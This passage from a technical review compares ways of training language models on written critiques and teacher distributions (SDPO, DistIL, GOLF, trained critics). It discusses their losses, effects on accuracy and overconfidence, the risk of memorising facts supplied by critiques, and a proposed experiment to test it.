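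These scores are somewhat too high because they are the best from any point in training, chosen on the test problems. The critic, a 32-billion-parameter model, was also given the reference solution. The critique's lead over the solution still has a plausible explanation. A reference solution words everything differently, so the teacher penalized nearly every word of the model's attempt, including the correct steps. The critique copied the correct steps exactly and rewrote only from the first error onwards, which confined the penalties to the mistake. Writing that a step was correct, without copying it, did not work because the teacher then favoured other wordings. This suggests that a critique of a biography should repeat the true sentences and change only the false claim.

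Learning from text has beaten learning from scores in nearly all these tests, but the text usually came with extra information, such as a solution or the knowledge of a larger model. A fairer test would give both methods the same information. SDPO's runs on science questions come closest to this, and its average lead there was under four points.

### When a better teacher makes the model worse

Moving a model towards a teacher that gives better answers sounds safe. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that it can lower the model's average reward. SDPO's basic loss is the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities π are from the teacher's probabilities *q*:

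$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}$$

In an idealised small step, this loss moves the *logarithm* of each probability towards the teacher's and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Agrawal and colleagues propose the forward cross-entropy instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DistIL}} = -\sum_a q(a)\,\log \pi(a)$$

This loss changes the model's probabilities directly. The table uses made-up numbers for three possible answers and shows the model's probabilities moving a tenth of the way to the teacher's.

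| Answer | Reward | Model | Teacher | After an SDPO step | After a DistIL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 50% | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 75% | 5% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| Bad | 0 | 20% | 45% | 25.5% | 22.5% |
| Average reward | | 0.425 | 0.525 | 0.410 | 0.435 |

The teacher is better on average, but it almost never gives the mediocre answer. SDPO's loss is very sensitive to this difference, so it moves probability away from the mediocre answer and puts too much of it on the bad one. With DistIL, the average reward moves a tenth of the way towards the teacher's.

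If the teacher stayed the same and the model could copy it perfectly, training with either loss would eventually produce the same model, so the objection is about how the model changes during training. Those changes matter in practice because training stops early and the teacher often changes along with the model.

Agrawal and colleagues also object that SDPO scores each word only by how much the teacher agrees with it at that point. An early word may look harmless and still lead the model to a later error. DistIL includes some of the teacher's later disagreement in the scores of earlier words.

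On science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% after five hours of training with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with GRPO. On programming problems, the scores were 48.2%, 46.7% and 40.5%. DistIL's lead over SDPO is fairly small, and it is unclear from these scores which of the two changes produced it. The feedback consisted of correct solutions and records of running code, so none of these runs tested written critiques.

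### Pooled critiques and trained critics

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces GOLF, a method that puts all the failed attempts at a question into one prompt, along with their critiques, and asks the model for a better answer. Combining them can help because one attempt may have a good idea that another lacks. If the original attempts did badly enough, a successful revision replaces one of them in training. On tests of chat and writing, Qwen3-8B averaged 69.3 with GOLF and 67.0 with a similar method that used only separate critiques. GPT-4o judged the answers, and it may have rewarded style as much as substance.

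*RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) trains the critic as well as the model, and rewards the critic when the revised answer is correct. A small Llama model scored 36.6% on a set of maths problems after reward-only training, 39.6% with a fixed critic and 46.6% when the critic and the model learned together. The finished system still uses the critic to answer questions, so these figures do not show that the model's first answers improved. Critique-RL found that a critic with this reward can become too cautious, so it may also need a reward for judging answers correctly.

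### Facts that only the critic knows

Song and colleagues tested models on puzzles, mathematics and creative writing. The other studies add code, tool use, science questions and general chat. Some of the science questions require knowledge, but none of these tests counts the false claims in an answer written from memory. There appears to be no published test in which a model uses one of these methods to learn from written critiques of its factual errors and then answers without critiques. FENCE comes closest, but its system removed facts it judged unfamiliar to the model.

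A critique of a logic puzzle can point out a step that the model could have worked out, and the lesson may help with the next puzzle. But if a critique supplies an actor's birth year, the model can copy it into the second answer without having known it. Training can then make the model memorise that year, but this doesn't teach it anything about other actors. The habit of giving an exact year does carry over, and may lead to confident guessing. This is an inference from how the methods work, not a finding.

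The risk should depend on the loss. The table uses the actor born in 1964 again and compares a model that has partly learned the year with one that has not learned it. It treats the year as the whole answer. Before the critique, both models give the other years a combined 10%. With the critique, both give 90% to 1964, 5% to 1962 and a combined 5% to the other years. The last three columns show how strongly one training step pushes up the score from which the model calculates the probability of 1964.

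| Probability of 1964 without the critique | SDPO | RL from Text Feedback | DistIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

SDPO pushes the model toward the year in proportion to the probability the model already gives it, so it strengthens a half-remembered fact and barely teaches an unknown one. The symmetrical version of the loss that Hübotter and colleagues use in practice has the same property. RL from Text Feedback and DistIL push hardest on unknown facts. DistIL may therefore be the better loss for reasoning but still carry more of the risk, described earlier, of teaching a model unfamiliar facts.

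Research on adding facts to models gives this calculation some support. *RoCo-ACE* (2026) trains a model to answer as it does when given a reference text, and needs an extra correction for facts that are missing from the model's own answers. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) uses retrieved passages in a similar way, but stores what the model learns in a separate memory and leaves the original model unchanged. Both methods are meant to teach new facts, so memorising is the goal, and neither starts from a critique of a mistake.

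### Copying the teacher's confidence

*Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) provides more direct evidence that models pick up habits that make sense only for the teacher. It reports that models trained in this way referred to "the given solution" in tests where they had only the question.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted words such as "wait" and "perhaps" in a model's answers to maths problems. The model used 182.5 of these words per answer when it worked alone and 8.8 when it could see the solution. The researchers then trained the model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other. Its accuracy on AIME24 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on answers written alone, and to 20.2% after training on answers written with the solution visible. All the training answers were correct, so the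 damage must have come from how the model had reached them.

The loss is sometimes smaller. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), a model's average score on five sets of competition problems fell from 16.1% to between 13.9% and 15.4%. The same model showed no clear loss when it could reason at length before answering.

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer science questions and state how likely each answer was to be right. The two training methods in the table are SDPO and SDFT, a similar method whose teacher sees worked examples. The accuracy of the SDPO versions is calculated from the published confidence figures.

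| Training | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 89.7% | 58.7 points |
| SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | 48.1 points |
| SDPO | 80.6% | 93.5% | 12.9 points |
| SDPO with corrected confidence | 80.3% | 77.0% | −3.3 points |

Zhang and colleagues argue that the teacher is sure because it has seen the answer, and that the model copies this certainty without the evidence for it. Stated confidence did rise, but accuracy rose faster, so the trained models were less overconfident than the original. That may not happen with birth dates, because learning some dates would not make the model more accurate about others. Its confidence about those other dates could then rise without any gain in accuracy.

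Their remedy is to have the model answer each training question several times and to replace its stated confidence with the share of those answers that were right. This removed nearly all the overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. For facts, the same count could show when the model should learn to write "I don't know" instead of the date in the critique.

A critique may also be wrong. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models shown critiques during training may learn to follow them indiscriminately. In RL from Text Feedback, the reward provides some protection, since a second answer that copies a false correction should score badly. This works only if the reward is based on evidence, like the claim-level rewards in the previous section.

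### An experiment on critiques and facts

An experiment could separate useful learning from memorising and guessing. Researchers would first ask a model each of several thousand questions many times, and sort the facts into those it usually recalls, those it sometimes recalls and those it never does. They would then train copies of the model on its wrong answers with different feedback:

| Feedback during training | What it would test |
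|---|---|
| "Incorrect" and nothing else | Whether the words of a critique matter |
| A critique that locates and explains the error but withholds the right fact | Whether the model can learn caution or better recall |
| The same critique with the right fact | Whether the model also learns the fact |
| The right fact alone | Whether the explanation adds anything |

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar answer-only condition for reasoning tasks in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* They found that giving the teacher more information did not always make it better, and that the best choice of what information to give it varied with the task and model size.

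After training, each copy would answer questions without a critique, and could decline to answer. Reworded questions, and questions that need the fact as one step, would show whether the model had learned more than a fixed phrase. The most important test would use facts that never came up in training and that the original model did not know. If training on critiques that supply facts leads a model to guess, the copy trained that way should give more wrong answers on this test than the copy whose critiques withheld the facts. Researchers would also have to check that each copy still recalled what the model knew before training, and repeat the training with both SDPO's loss and DistIL's.

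Factuality scores are noisy. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that scoring the same model twice on 64 prompts gave results 1.5 points apart. Regenerating a test set moved an unchanged model's scores by about 19 points. The copies should therefore answer the same questions, and the same judge should score them in the same session with the same search results.
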